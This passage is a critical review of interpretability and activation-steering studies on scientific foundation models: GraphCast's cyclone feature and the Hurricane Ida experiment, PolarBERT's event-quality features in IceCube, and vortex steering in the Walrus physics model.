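To find the patterns GraphCast uses internally, MacMillan and Ouellette ran the model for one step on six-hourly ERA5 data from 1979 to 2019, which gave 2.39 billion node vectors per layer. They trained TopK sparse autoencoders on layer 8 of 16 and mostly analyzed one with 4,096 features, 32 of them active at each node.

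Many features vary with the time of day or year. Some are active over deserts in the early morning, others over rainforests by day or along the tropical rain belt. Two features rise and fall with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast has no ice variable in its inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other fields, but note that they have shown only a correlation. Anything in the Arctic with a yearly cycle will correlate with sea ice to some extent. A stricter test would subtract the average seasonal cycle and check whether the features still differ in years with unusually little ice.

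Other features, called grid-locked features, are active in patterns that follow the model's mesh, often regardless of the weather. Nodes left over from the coarser meshes have more and longer connections than the rest, so their vectors differ systematically, but the SAE treats all nodes alike. Naming a grid-locked feature after the region where it is active would be misleading, because the mesh explains its location. It is not known whether these features harm the forecasts.

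MacMillan and Ouellette trained another SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights to separate what GraphCast learned from what is already in the data. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, so a cycle alone is not evidence of learning. The most active features of the untrained copy mainly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those of the trained model looked much more like weather patterns. They compared the features by eye. Measuring how well the untrained copy's best feature detects cyclones would be more informative.

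### The cyclone feature

For cyclones, the researchers had labels from volunteers, who had outlined cyclones on maps from 2019 to 2021. They trained a separate logistic probe on each sparse feature to predict whether a node lay inside an outline. The best feature, 3243, reached an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

An F1 of 0.01 is well above chance here, although MacMillan and Ouellette describe the neuron as essentially a random predictor. Nodes outside cyclones outnumber those inside by about 10,000 to one in this dataset, so guessing gives an F1 of about 0.0002. This imbalance can keep F1 low even for a neuron that is far more active in cyclones than elsewhere. If a neuron marked 90% of cyclone nodes and only 1% of the others, it would make about 100 false marks for every 0.9 correct ones, and its F1 would be less than 0.02.

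The comparison also favours the sparse feature because it can draw on all 512 neurons, so a linear probe on the full vector would be a fairer comparison. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, the best single neuron reached an F1 of 0.30 and outperformed one of the SAEs. For atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary high-pressure system diverts other weather, no feature in any of the SAEs scored above 0.1. The method therefore finds only some of the phenomena that meteorologists recognise.

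Liu and colleagues tested whether the cyclone feature depends on a particular SAE training run. They trained five SAEs on layer 8 from different random starting points and compared each feature's active nodes with the observed extent of 205 cyclones. The best feature's median F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the runs. Its lead over the second-best feature was 0.308 in one run but only 0.027 in another. GraphCast therefore encodes the position of cyclones robustly, but how well a single feature captures it varies with the SAE.

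Their best feature was weak as Hurricane Dorian formed in August 2019 and covered only part of the cyclone. On 1 September, with the storm near its peak, its F1 score reached 0.846. In the deeper layers, the best features matched the cyclone's position six hours ahead better than its present position, which is consistent with the last layers having to produce the next state of the atmosphere. Liu and colleagues stress that such matches do not establish whether GraphCast relies on the features.

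### Strengthening Hurricane Ida

MacMillan and Ouellette tested this by changing the strength of feature 3243 during a ten-day forecast. They started the forecast from 28 August 2021, when Hurricane Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly in the Gulf of Mexico. At each of the 40 steps, they multiplied the feature's strength by $1+\gamma$ at every node, using $\gamma=\pm0.05$, $\pm0.1$ and $\pm0.5$, with $\gamma=0$ for comparison.

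The forecast hurricane steadily strengthened as $\gamma$ increased, with faster winds and lower central pressure, and steadily weakened as $\gamma$ decreased. At $\gamma=0.5$ the storm grew out of control and became unphysical. At all other settings it kept roughly the same path and died out over land. The other cyclones the researchers tried responded similarly.

A small $\gamma$ can have a large effect because the changes accumulate. Each step starts with the storm as altered by the previous step, so the edit multiplies a feature that is already stronger. If every step made the storm 1% stronger and nothing counteracted it, the storm would be 49% stronger after 40 steps. At 5% per step, it would be seven times as strong. Real storms and good models have counteracting processes, such as friction over land, but these were evidently not enough at $\gamma=0.5$.

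The weaker storms at negative $\gamma$ are evidence that the forecast uses the feature. The evidence that the feature specifically represents cyclones is less complete. For small edits, almost any direction in the activations would strengthen the wind when added and weaken it when subtracted, or the reverse, so a monotonic response does not distinguish this feature from others. The researchers did not test this by scaling another feature active in the same storm, or by adding a random vector of the same length at the same nodes. MacMillan and Ouellette also note that a feature of this kind might detect only strong rotation of the air, not hurricanes specifically.

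Because the method multiplies the feature's strength by $1+\gamma$, it has no effect where the feature is inactive and its strength is zero. Scaling the feature can therefore intensify a storm that GraphCast already encodes, but it cannot directly add one that the model has missed. The Dorian case suggests that the feature is weakest when a storm is young.

### Checking the altered storm against physics

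The researchers next examined whether the altered forecasts were physically consistent. Two of their checks, mass continuity and hydrostatic balance, should hold approximately throughout the atmosphere. For hydrostatic balance they compared the temperature in a layer of air with the temperature implied by its thickness:

$$\frac{T_k+T_{k-1}}{2}=-\frac{g}{R_d\,\ln(p_k/p_{k-1})}\,(Z_k-Z_{k-1}).$$

Here $T$ is the temperature corrected for humidity, $Z$ the height of a pressure level, $g$ gravity and $R_d=287$ the gas constant of dry air. If a forecast puts the 600 and 500 hPa levels 1,420 metres apart, the average temperature between them should be 266.2 K. If the forecast's average is 265 K, the residual is 1.2 K. ERA5 deviates by around 0.1 K at 500 hPa. Apart from the runaway case, the altered forecasts largely satisfied both laws on average. But a violation in a small area may barely change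 the average, just as a bad cyclone forecast may barely change a global error score.

The third check, gradient wind balance, applies to the storm itself. Around the eye, the inward push of the pressure gradient should roughly equal the sum of the centrifugal force and the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation:

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{v^2}{r}+fv,$$

where $v$ is the speed of the wind around the eye, $r$ the distance from it and $f$ a number that depends on latitude. The researchers computed the wind that the forecast pressure field implies and compared it with the forecast wind. For intermediate values of $\gamma$ the two agreed well. This is a meaningful result, because an edit that simply raised the wind speed and left the pressure alone would have failed.

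But the equation has many solutions. At $r=50$ km and $f=6.6\times10^{-5}$ per second, the value at Ida's latitude in the Gulf, a wind of 40 metres per second balances a pressure surface that rises by 3.5 metres per kilometre away from the eye, and a wind of 50 metres per second balances a rise of 5.4 metres per kilometre. Both storms pass the test, although at most one of them can be the storm that occurred.

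Chalumeau and colleagues found that the ensemble models FGN and GenCast forecast cyclones that are too weak, yet wind and pressure in these forecasts vary together almost as they should. The rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. A model can learn the relation between wind and pressure from storms of every size, but that relation does not determine how strong a particular storm will become.

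The balance in the altered Ida forecasts may also come from GraphCast's later computation rather than from the feature. After the edit, GraphCast runs eight more layers and then up to 39 further steps. Because it was trained on data in which wind and pressure are nearly always consistent, this computation could restore the balance after an arbitrary disturbance. MacMillan and Ouellette mention such self-repair as a possible explanation and leave it to future research.

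The experiment also does not address the failures that Sun and Zhang and their colleagues studied. In those tests, the model had to predict an extreme from the weather a few days earlier, whereas in the Ida experiment the researchers strengthened the feature themselves at every step. GraphCast's later layers can evidently produce a stronger storm when the feature is stronger, but the model may still fail to strengthen the feature when a real storm is about to exceed anything in its training data. Researchers could test this by measuring the feature in forecasts of exceptionally intense cyclones and checking whether it levels off where the predicted winds do. If it does, they could choose a value of $\gamma$ using past storms, apply it to later ones, and score the forecasts against observed winds, counting false alarms.

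MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that steering could generate unlikely storm scenarios with little computation, a use that requires plausibility more than accuracy. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, generate such a scenario by changing a weather model's input instead. They used the model to find small changes to the initial conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would turn it west, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012 before it struck the US East Coast. The resulting storm followed a track like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. Changing the initial state has a practical advantage over changing activations, because researchers can run a physics-based model from the same state to check whether it also produces the storm.

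## A neutrino model that encodes detector quality without using it

PolarBERT is a foundation model for IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole, and its main task is to predict the direction a neutrino came from. Its activations encode how bright a detection is and how free it is of likely noise, but deleting that information hardly changes the accuracy of the predicted directions. A second head, trained on the same activations to estimate the error in each prediction, does depend on that information. The researchers compared each deletion with deletions of similar features, a control that the Hurricane Ida experiment lacked.

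### How IceCube measures a direction

Neutrinos are almost massless particles without electric charge. They rarely interact with matter and travel in straight lines, so a neutrino's direction points back to its source. IceCube detects them indirectly. When a neutrino hits the ice, it produces charged particles that move faster than light does in ice and so emit a faint glow called Cherenkov light. IceCube's *Detector* page describes 5,160 light sensors on 86 vertical cables, frozen into the ice at depths of 1,450 to 2,450 metres. Most of the cables are 125 metres apart and have a sensor every 17 metres.

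The arrival times of the light indicate a particle's direction. A muon, a heavy relative of the electron, takes about 57 nanoseconds to travel from one sensor to the next one below it and about 420 nanoseconds to travel from one cable to the next. Muons leave long tracks, which are comparatively easy to reconstruct. Other neutrino interactions cause cascades, compact bursts of light that contain much less information about direction.

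The sensors also register noise, mainly from radioactive decay in their own glass. IceCube flags a pulse as auxiliary if no neighbouring sensor on the same cable recorded light within a microsecond of it. Many flagged pulses are noise, but others are isolated photons from a real signal (Kelley, 2026, *The IceCube Detector*), so the flag is an imperfect label for noise.

### PolarBERT and its task

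The model, introduced in *PolarBERT* (Timiryasov, Tastet and Ruchayskiy, 2024), receives each event as a sequence of pulses, each with a sensor number, an arrival time, an amount of light and the auxiliary flag. During pretraining it learns to identify hidden sensors and to predict the total light of the event, and neither task requires knowing where the neutrino came from. An extra position at the start of the sequence, the CLS token, gathers information from all the pulses. Its final activation, a vector of 256 numbers, is the only input to the direction head, so no information can reach the head by another path and undo an edit to this vector.

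The developers then fine-tuned the whole network on the true directions of simulated neutrinos from a public competition. The competition dataset holds nearly 140 million events, and the competition ranks entries by the mean angle between predicted and true direction (Bukhari, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023, *IceCube*). A random guess scores 90°. The winning entry scored 0.960 radians (55°), and *PolarBERT, a foundation model for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (2025) reports 0.984 radians (56°). The image-based network in *Neutrino Fingerprints* (Verbeken, Tori and Ginis, 2026) reached 63°.

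These averages look poor because the dataset includes many faint events that hardly constrain the direction. For events above 10 teraelectronvolts, the best competition entry was accurate to better than 0.5° on tracks and 5° on cascades.

### Finding features and testing their labels

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, ran one million simulated events through PolarBERT and divided them into five non-overlapping sets. They trained a sparse autoencoder on 75% of the events and chose its settings on another 10%, using only measures of reconstruction and sparsity. They used 7% to search for features that matched physical concepts, 6% to retest the matches, and the last 2% for interventions. With 1,024 features in the dictionary, some will match a concept by chance, and the retest on new events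 should expose them.

The SAE reconstructs the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.994, using 16 features per event on average. Passing its reconstruction to the direction head instead of the original activation moves the predicted direction by 0.65° on average.

The team called an event clean if auxiliary pulses made up less than 5% of its pulses and less than 5% of its light. One feature has an AUROC of 0.911 for separating bright, clean events from dim ones dominated by auxiliary pulses. But these classes also differ in other ways, including brightness. If every clean event had 200 units of light and every noisy one had 50, a feature that measured only the amount of light would separate them perfectly. That feature's AUROC would fall to 0.5 if the clean and noisy events being compared had equal amounts of light.

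Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore matched events on total light, the number of pulses, the number of non-auxiliary pulses, and the two angles of the true direction. The feature's AUROC fell to 0.79, so some of the original separation came from these other properties, but most of it remained. Among clean events, the feature also separates bright from dim ones with an AUROC of 0.82, so the team labels it "bright-clean" rather than "clean".

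Matching can fail when the classes hardly overlap. For a feature that responds to auxiliary pulses, the team found no usable pairs of clean and noisy events with the same number of non-auxiliary pulses, so matching could not control for that number.

The team also trained the SAE four times from different random starting points. Every run produced a counterpart of the bright-clean feature, which passed all the matching tests in three runs. The auxiliary feature passed in only one run. As another check, the researchers added artificial auxiliary pulses to the events. This weakened the bright-clean feature and strengthened the auxiliary one, as expected from their labels.

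Most of the 1,024 features matched none of the concepts tested. No feature of the final layer encodes the depth of an event in the detector, but an SAE trained on the second layer has a depth feature with an AUROC of 0.986. Examining the features of only one layer can therefore miss information that the model encodes in another layer.

### Removing and writing features

To test whether the direction head uses a feature, the team set that feature to zero, decoded the edited activation and measured the change in angular error. For comparison, they removed 20 control features active on a similar share of events. The same SAE decodes every edited activation, so any reconstruction error affects the controls too.

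Removing the bright-clean feature raised the angular error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for the controls. Removing its counterparts in the other three SAEs changed the error by between −0.039° and 0.029°. For comparison, replacing the entire activation with its average moved the predicted direction by 56.4°.

PolarBERT might spread event quality over many features, so the team also removed all 194 features that become steadily less active as the share of auxiliary pulses rises. The error changed by −0.02°, while removing a typical control set of the same size added 7.7°. In one of the other SAEs, removing the corresponding family of features added about 10°. That family included a feature that the SAE needs for reconstruction and that did not pass as a clean-event feature. A study that trained only that SAE could have concluded that the direction head uses event quality.

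The rule for declaring a feature causal requires an effect $T$ of at least 0.05° and a score of at least 2 on

$$z(T)=\frac{T-\text{mean}(T_{\text{ctrl}})}{\text{std}(T_{\text{ctrl}})},$$

where $T_{\text{ctrl}}$ are the effects of the controls. A further condition requires the effect to be specific to the concept. A few influential controls can make the score very hard to pass. When the team removed the bright-clean feature together with a weaker clean-event feature, the median control effect was 0.024° but the mean was 0.844°. If 19 controls had the median effect and one had an effect of 16.4°, the mean would be 0.844° and a real effect would need to reach about 8° to pass. The negative result therefore rests mainly on the tiny size of the effects.

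The researchers also wrote features into events where they did not belong, for instance by giving noisy events the bright-clean values of clean ones. In ten such experiments, the error changed by at most 0.12°, and no change stood out from the controls. These experiments are less informative than the removals, because raising an event's cleanliness value adds no information about where the neutrino came from.

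All these tests measure the change in error, whereas the 56.4° measures how far the prediction moves. Predictions can move without changing the average error. For example, if two predictions are each 20° off and an edit makes one 25° off and the other 15° off, both have moved by at least 5° but the average error is still 20°. The removals therefore show that the bright-clean feature contributes almost nothing to the accuracy of the predicted directions, but they don't prove that removing it leaves the predictions unchanged.

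The team's sensitivity analysis gives some independent evidence. For each event $i$, the matrix $J_i$ describes how the predicted direction changes with small changes to the activation. Averaging over $n$ events,

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i^{\top}J_i,$$

gives the directions in activation space to which the head is most sensitive overall. One axis accounts for 98% of this total, and it has a cosine of at most 0.15 with any validated feature.

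The conference abstract *Sparse autoencoders for a neutrino foundation model* (Ioannou-Nikolaides and Bonnet-Guerrini, 2026) describes the head as relying on this single axis. That is misleading for most events, since the axis captures a median of 0% of an individual event's sensitivity. A few very sensitive events can dominate the total. For example, if one event in ten has a sensitivity of 1,000 along the axis and the other nine each have a sensitivity of 1 in other directions, the axis accounts for 99% of the total sensitivity but none of the sensitivity in the other nine events.

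The original SAE might have split the activations in a way that doesn't suit the direction head. To check this, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained further SAEs to preserve the head's output. These did contain features whose removal changed the predicted direction, but none of those features passed validation for any physical concept.

### Why strengthening a useful feature does harm

One dense feature, active on about 41% of events, behaves differently. Its average strength rises with the amount of light, but it barely separates bright events from dim ones (AUROC 0.53), so it fails as a brightness feature. Removing it still adds 15.0° of error on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim ones. All four SAEs contain at least one feature like this.

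Strengthening this feature also increases the error, so the plot of error against feature strength is V-shaped, with its minimum at the natural value. A simplified head that computes a direction from the angle of a two-dimensional activation shows how this can happen. If the activation is $(3,4)$, the correct angle is 53°, and the feature contributes $(2,0)$, then removing the feature leaves $(1,4)$, an angle of 76°, and doubling it gives $(5,4)$, an angle of 39°. Both edits produce an error because training fitted the head to the feature's natural contribution.

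Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the feature supports a well-formed activation and that the head does not treat a larger value as more brightness. The V-shape alone cannot establish this, because raising or lowering a feature that encoded a simple quantity, such as compass direction, would also turn the prediction away from the right answer and increase the error. The failed concept test is better evidence that the feature doesn't measure brightness.

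### A head that depends on event quality

A head that predicts errors has an obvious reason to use event quality. The team kept PolarBERT's weights fixed and trained a small network on the same 256 numbers to predict

$$\ell=\ln(1+\Delta\psi),$$

where $\Delta\psi$ is the angular error in degrees. Because of the logarithm, a shift of $M_1$ in the output multiplies $1+\Delta\psi$ by $e^{M_1}$. Removing the bright-clean feature shifts the output by 0.31, a factor of 1.36, so a predicted error of 4° becomes 5.8°. The table compares the two heads.

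| Features removed | Direction head, change in angular error | Uncertainty head, shift $M_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean feature | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| Bright-clean and a weaker clean-event feature | +0.03° | +0.32 |
| 194 features that decline with auxiliary pulses | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| Auxiliary feature | 0.00° | −0.059 |
| 135 features that rise with auxiliary pulses | −0.01° | −0.085 |

The signs fit the labels, since an event should look less reliable without evidence of cleanliness and more reliable without evidence of noise. Removing the bright-clean feature had a clear effect in all four SAEs, with shifts from 0.19 to 0.61. Removing only the auxiliary feature had an effect above the team's threshold in just one. The columns are not fully comparable, because one measures accuracy and the other measures the output itself. But the uncertainty head results show that deleting these features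 can change a prediction, a positive control that the triage study lacked for its SAE edits.

Whether a model uses a feature therefore depends on the head. Training one head can also affect what information remains for other heads. A linear probe recovered an event's total light with an $R^2$ of 0.997 before PolarBERT was fine-tuned to predict direction, and 0.960 afterwards.

PolarBERT's uncertainty head identifies the events on which the model is already accurate, but does not improve its direction estimates. The median error is 51.3° over all test events and 3.2° over the 20% with the lowest predicted error. Selecting the 20% with the most light, the best single observable, gives a median of 20.2°. When half the events are kept, the medians are 11.2° using predicted error and 37.7° using light.

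A selection that combined several observables would be a stronger baseline. The team trained a classifier on five observables to separate the quarter of events with the largest errors from the quarter with the smallest. Its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.925 for the uncertainty head. The activation therefore adds information beyond those five observables, but its benefit over a good conventional selection is probably smaller than the gap between 3.2° and 20.2°.

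The sparse features explain part of what the uncertainty head does but are not needed to build it. A linear regression on the full activation selects events equally well, and the bright-clean feature alone is a poor selector because it is inactive on about 86% of events. The head is also overconfident at intermediate errors and would need recalibration before physicists could use its values as error bars. *Neural posterior estimation of the neutrino direction in IceCube* (2026), by IceCube researchers, instead estimates a probability distribution over possible directions.

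### Simulated events and a changing detector

PolarBERT's pretraining, its fine-tuning and all of these tests used simulated events. The SAE needs no labels, so researchers could train one on real data. But the matching used the true direction, and training the uncertainty head requires the true error of each event, both of which are available only in simulation.

Unmodelled noise could be a serious problem for such a head. Yu, Kamp and Argüelles (2025), in *Reducing Simulation Dependence in Neutrino Telescopes with Masked Point Transformers*, trained another network on simulated events without random noise and tested it on events with noise. Its median error rose from 2.2° to 20.5°. Pretraining on unlabelled noisy events limited the error to 5.0°. The error hardly changed when the training and test events both contained noise but at slightly different rates. An uncertainty head trained on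 simulated events could remain confident about events with an effect missing from the simulation. A study with real data could test whether the bright-clean feature still matches its label, but Timiryasov and colleagues note that only the IceCube collaboration can publish such studies.

The result also comes from a single model, which is not particularly strong. *CURTAIN* (Magel, Yu and Argüelles, 2026) compared small networks on simulated tracks in a simplified detector. PolarBERT's median error was 7.17° at best, compared with 3.22° for a different network without pretraining and 1.78° for that network with the paper's own pretraining method. Each figure comes from a single training run. A more accurate direction model might make more use of event quality, for instance to give less weight to doubtful pulses.

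The detector has also gained five new cables with more than 600 light sensors and calibration instruments (IceCube, 2026). PolarBERT identifies sensors by number, so it has no learned vectors for the new ones. Kelley explains that the new sensors also lack the wired connection that the old ones use to check whether a neighbouring sensor detected light. The auxiliary flag comes from that check, so physicists would need another definition of a clean event before repeating these tests on data from the new sensors.

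## The Walrus physics model and steering across physical systems

Walrus is a foundation model that predicts how simulated fluids, gases and chemical mixtures change over time. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) added a single direction to its activations, and vortices appeared in a smooth flow. The same direction also altered other physical systems, including a chemical reaction in which nothing flows. The experiments are good evidence that Walrus is steerable, but weaker evidence that the direction represents rotation in general. The team judged the results from images. *Physics Steering* reports no comparison with random directions and no test of whether the steered simulations obey the equations of physics.

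### A model trained on simulations

Physicists describe a moving liquid or a spreading chemical with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies in space. Solving them accurately on a computer can take months. A surrogate model approximates the solution with less computation, and a neural network can learn to do this from finished simulations. *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) provides 15 terabytes of such simulations in 16 datasets, on subjects from sound waves to exploding stars. Each dataset covers one physical system and stores snapshots at regular intervals. Within most datasets, the simulations differ in starting conditions, physical parameters or both.

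Walrus learned mostly from The Well. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, describe it as a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, which its developers at Polymathic AI trained on 19 physical scenarios. Like Aurora and GraphCast, Walrus has an encoder, a processor and a decoder. The encoder turns each two-dimensional snapshot into a grid of 32 by 32 vectors, and the processor consists of 40 blocks. The model predicts the change from one snapshot to the next:

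$$\hat U_{t+1}=\hat U_t+F(\hat U_t,\hat U_{t-1},\dots).$$

In a rollout, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next step, as in GraphCast's ten-day forecasts, so errors can accumulate. Ohana and colleagues measured this with several small networks. Their error score divides the typical error by the natural variation of the field,

$$\text{VRMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\langle(\hat U-U)^2\rangle}{\langle(U-\langle U\rangle)^2\rangle}},$$

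where the angle brackets are averages, so always predicting the field's mean scores 1. The table gives the results of one convolutional network on the four systems that Fear and colleagues later steered.

| System | One step | Steps 6–12 of a rollout | Steps 13–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear flow | 0.16 | 2.33 | above 10 |
| Rayleigh–Bénard convection | 0.22 | above 10 | above 10 |
| Euler gas flow | 0.15 | 4.98 | above 10 |
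| Gray–Scott chemistry | 0.03 | 0.29 | 7.62 |

The network trained for only 12 hours on one processor, and its rollouts all started at the beginning of a simulation, whereas the one-step tests also used later moments. Walrus is far larger and presumably does much better. But Fear and colleagues compare images from frames 24 to 64 of their rollouts without reporting how far the unsteered rollout had already drifted from the true simulation. Their experiments therefore show how steering changes Walrus's prediction, which may already be wrong by those frames.

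### Building a steering direction

Most of the experiments start from shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. If the layers stay smooth and parallel, the flow is laminar. Small disturbances at the boundary between them can also grow and roll up into vortices. The Well's simulations follow the velocity $\mathbf{u}$, the pressure $p$ and the concentration $s$ of a tracer, which is like a dye carried along by the fluid:

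$$\frac{\partial\mathbf{u}}{\partial t}+\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla\mathbf{u}=-\nabla p+\nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u},\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial t}+\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla s=D\nabla^2 s,\qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u}=0.$$

The viscosity $\nu$ is 1 divided by the Reynolds number, and the tracer's diffusivity $D$ is $\nu$ divided by the Schmidt number.

Fear and colleagues sorted shear-flow files into a group with vortices and a laminar group. They ran Walrus on both and recorded the activations of the last processor block, just before the decoder. At each position $i$ in space and time they subtracted the mean activation $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_i$ and divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, then took the difference between the averages of the two groups. The subtracted mean cancels, which leaves

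$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i=\frac{\text{mean of }\mathbf{a}_i\text{ with vortices}-\text{mean of }\mathbf{a}_i\text{ without}}{\sigma_i}.$$

If the groups differ by 2 at each of two positions, and activations typically vary by 1 at the first and by 4 at the second, the direction's entries there are 2 and 0.5.

The full direction $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ has a separate vector for every position, so it records where the vortices were. For use in other systems, the team also averaged it over all positions. For example, the vectors $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ average to $(1,0)$, which keeps only what they share. Steering with the averaged direction applies the same change at every position, so it contains no information about where a vortex should form.

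To steer the model, the team changed the activation $\mathbf{a}$ at every step of the rollout to

$$\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}+\alpha\,\|\mathbf{a}\|^2\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}{\|\boldsymbol{\Delta}\|^2}$$

and then rescaled $\mathbf{a}'$ to the length of $\mathbf{a}$. Take $\mathbf{a}=(3,4)$ and $\boldsymbol{\Delta}=(5,0)$, which both have length 5. With $\alpha=0.4$ the sum is $(5,4)$, and rescaling gives $(3.90,\,3.12)$. The second coordinate has shrunk although the direction has no component along it. With $\alpha=1$ it would shrink to 2.24. Strong steering therefore also weakens whatever else the activation encodes, which may be one reason why it distorts other fields.

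### Removing and creating vortices

Subtracting the full vortex direction from a shear flow with two prominent vortices gradually removed them. The flow became smoother as the strength increased from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1.0, until the layers were parallel. Fear and colleagues caution that an edit that suppressed all changes would look the same. Walrus predicts changes, so such an edit would leave the smooth starting state in place and appear to have removed the vortices.

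The team therefore added the direction to a laminar flow, where suppressing changes could not produce a vortex. Strengths of about 0.1 to 0.4 caused slight disturbances and the beginnings of rotation, and strengths of 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices. This rules out the simplest explanation of the earlier result, that steering only suppresses changes in the flow. How the vortices arise is still unclear, and the team asks whether Walrus disturbs the flow and then simulates it correctly, simulates altered but consistent physics, or makes a cosmetic change to the output.

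The appendix's file list conflicts with this account. The file listed for the suppression experiment has a Reynolds number of 50,000 and a Schmidt number of 0.2, which the appendix's list of regimes classes as laminar. The file listed for the creation experiment, with values of 500,000 and 1, appears among the flows with vortices. Swapping the two names would fix both entries, but another list describes the supposedly laminar file as containing a single vortex. The discrepancies probably arose from clerical errors or from the team using different simulations from the same file. Anyone repeating the experiment would still need to know which simulation the team steered.

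The lists also show a possible confounder. They assign each of the 28 combinations of four Reynolds numbers and seven Schmidt numbers to one regime. At a Reynolds number of 100,000, for example, the flow is laminar at a Schmidt number of 0.2 but has vortices at 0.1 and 0.5. The Schmidt number cannot cause this because it affects only the tracer, which does not appear in the velocity equation. The chosen simulations probably differ in their starting conditions, such as the number and width of the sliding layers, and the steering direction may include those differences. The team also steered files from the same groups it used to compute the direction, so the shear-flow results are not a test on new data unless it steered different simulations from those files.

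### Effects on pressure and velocity

Walrus predicts pressure and velocity along with the tracer, so a steered vortex should appear in all of them. Fear and colleagues report that the fields changed together and that the changes persisted to the end of the rollout. However, when they subtracted the full direction from a laminar flow, the pressure field was inverted relative to the result of adding it. The team notes that removing vorticity should have flattened the pressure field. The inverted field does not fit a vortex turning the other way either, because a developed vortex has low pressure at its centre whichever way it turns. The fluid needs a net inward force to stay on its circular path.

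If the decoder converts the full direction into a roughly fixed pattern, positive steering would add that pattern to the output and negative steering would subtract it, producing mirrored effects. Steering would then be close to painting a vortex onto the flow. Very small disturbances of a real shear flow can also have mirrored effects, but the vortices in these experiments are large.

The averaged direction gave more natural results. Negative steering no longer inverted the fields, and the flow looked more like a normal laminar one. Positive steering still produced a vortex, but it was smaller and less well formed than the one from the full direction, even at a strength of 0.7 rather than 0.2. The averaged result is better evidence that the direction represents a concept, because a spatially uniform change cannot specify where the vortex forms, so Walrus must have determined the position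 from the flow.

Steering also depends on the starting conditions, and works best when a flow is already close to forming vortices. Weak steering is then enough, and every field looks reasonable. The further a flow is from that point, the stronger the steering needed to produce a vortex, if one appears at all. Fear and colleagues report that at these higher strengths, the pressure and one component of the velocity are completely distorted.

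### Diffusion and speed

To find a diffusion direction, Fear and colleagues compared shear flows with the same Reynolds number but different Schmidt numbers. The appendix lists one file for each side of the comparison, with tracer diffusivities of $10^{-4}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. Adding the direction blurred the boundary between the fluid layers, and subtracting it sharpened it. Adding it also smoothed the velocity and enlarged the regions of low pressure, which they interpret as further signs of diffusion.

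The shear-flow equations contradict this interpretation. In them, raising $D$ changes only the tracer, so the velocity and pressure should stay the same. A higher viscosity would produce smoother velocity. The direction may therefore represent smoothness in general, or it may include another difference between the two files. The list of regimes classes the high-diffusion file as laminar and the low-diffusion file as having vortices. If that is correct, the diffusion direction partly points from vortices to laminar flow. Steering succeeded in changing the tracer, but under the equations the accompanying change in velocity is an error.

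To find a direction for speed, the team ran Walrus twice on the same laminar simulations, once with every saved frame and once with every second frame, so that the flow appeared to develop twice as fast in the second run. Adding the difference between the runs made a vortex form earlier in another shear flow, and subtracting it delayed the vortex. Since the listed source files are all laminar, the direction cannot simply be a stored picture of a vortex. But it could work by making the model predict larger changes at each step, without any representation of time.

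### Transfer to other physical systems

In Rayleigh–Bénard convection, a layer of fluid is heated from below and cooled from above, so warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks. Fear and colleagues applied the vortex direction from shear flow to this system at strengths of 0.1 and −0.1. With the averaged direction, positive steering made convection patterns appear earlier and grow larger, and negative steering reduced them. The pressure field changed far more than the buoyancy field, which shows the convection. With the full direction, both signs increased convection, but the zones of high and low pressure swapped places when the sign changed.

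The Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly heating drives a fluid, is a billion in the steered simulation. Convection between solid plates begins at about 1,700, so almost any disturbance will set this layer moving. That sensitivity could explain why adding and subtracting the full direction both increased convection. The result of subtracting the averaged direction is more informative, because sensitivity to disturbance cannot easily explain why it reduced convection.

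The Euler gas flow simulations model a compressible gas without viscosity, in which sudden jumps in pressure travel as shock waves. Adding the averaged vortex direction produced larger and more numerous rotating structures, especially at the shock fronts, and subtracting it reduced them. The team notes that real vortices would be expected in the same places. This is some evidence that the effect is physically plausible, although many other disturbances would also grow into vortices at sharp boundaries in a gas without viscosity.

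In a separate test on this system, adding the speed direction moved the shock fronts further by the same frame, and subtracting it held them back. Adding it also created rotating structures along both sides of one front. If steering had only changed the pace, steered frame 28 would match a later frame of the unsteered rollout, roughly frame 31 if the pace were 10% faster. The rotating structures suggest that no later frame would match, but Fear and colleagues do not report this comparison.

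**Gray–Scott chemistry.** Two chemicals, with concentrations $A$ and $B$, spread and react according to

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial t}=\delta_A\nabla^2A-AB^2+f(1-A),\qquad \frac{\partial B}{\partial t}=\delta_B\nabla^2B+AB^2-(f+k)B.$$

The feed rate $f$ controls the supply of the first chemical, and the kill rate $k$ controls the removal of the second. Depending on these rates, the concentrations form spots, mazes, spirals or moving patches called gliders. The equations contain no velocity, so a fluid vortex cannot exist in this system. Even so, adding the averaged vortex direction turned gliders into patterns that looked much like the spirals in The Well. Fear and colleagues call this their most surprising result and suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation or spiralling.

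But gliders and spirals are close neighbours in this system. Ohana and colleagues simulated six patterns, with the following rates.

| Pattern | Feed rate $f$ | Kill rate $k$ | Distance from gliders |
|---|---|---|---|
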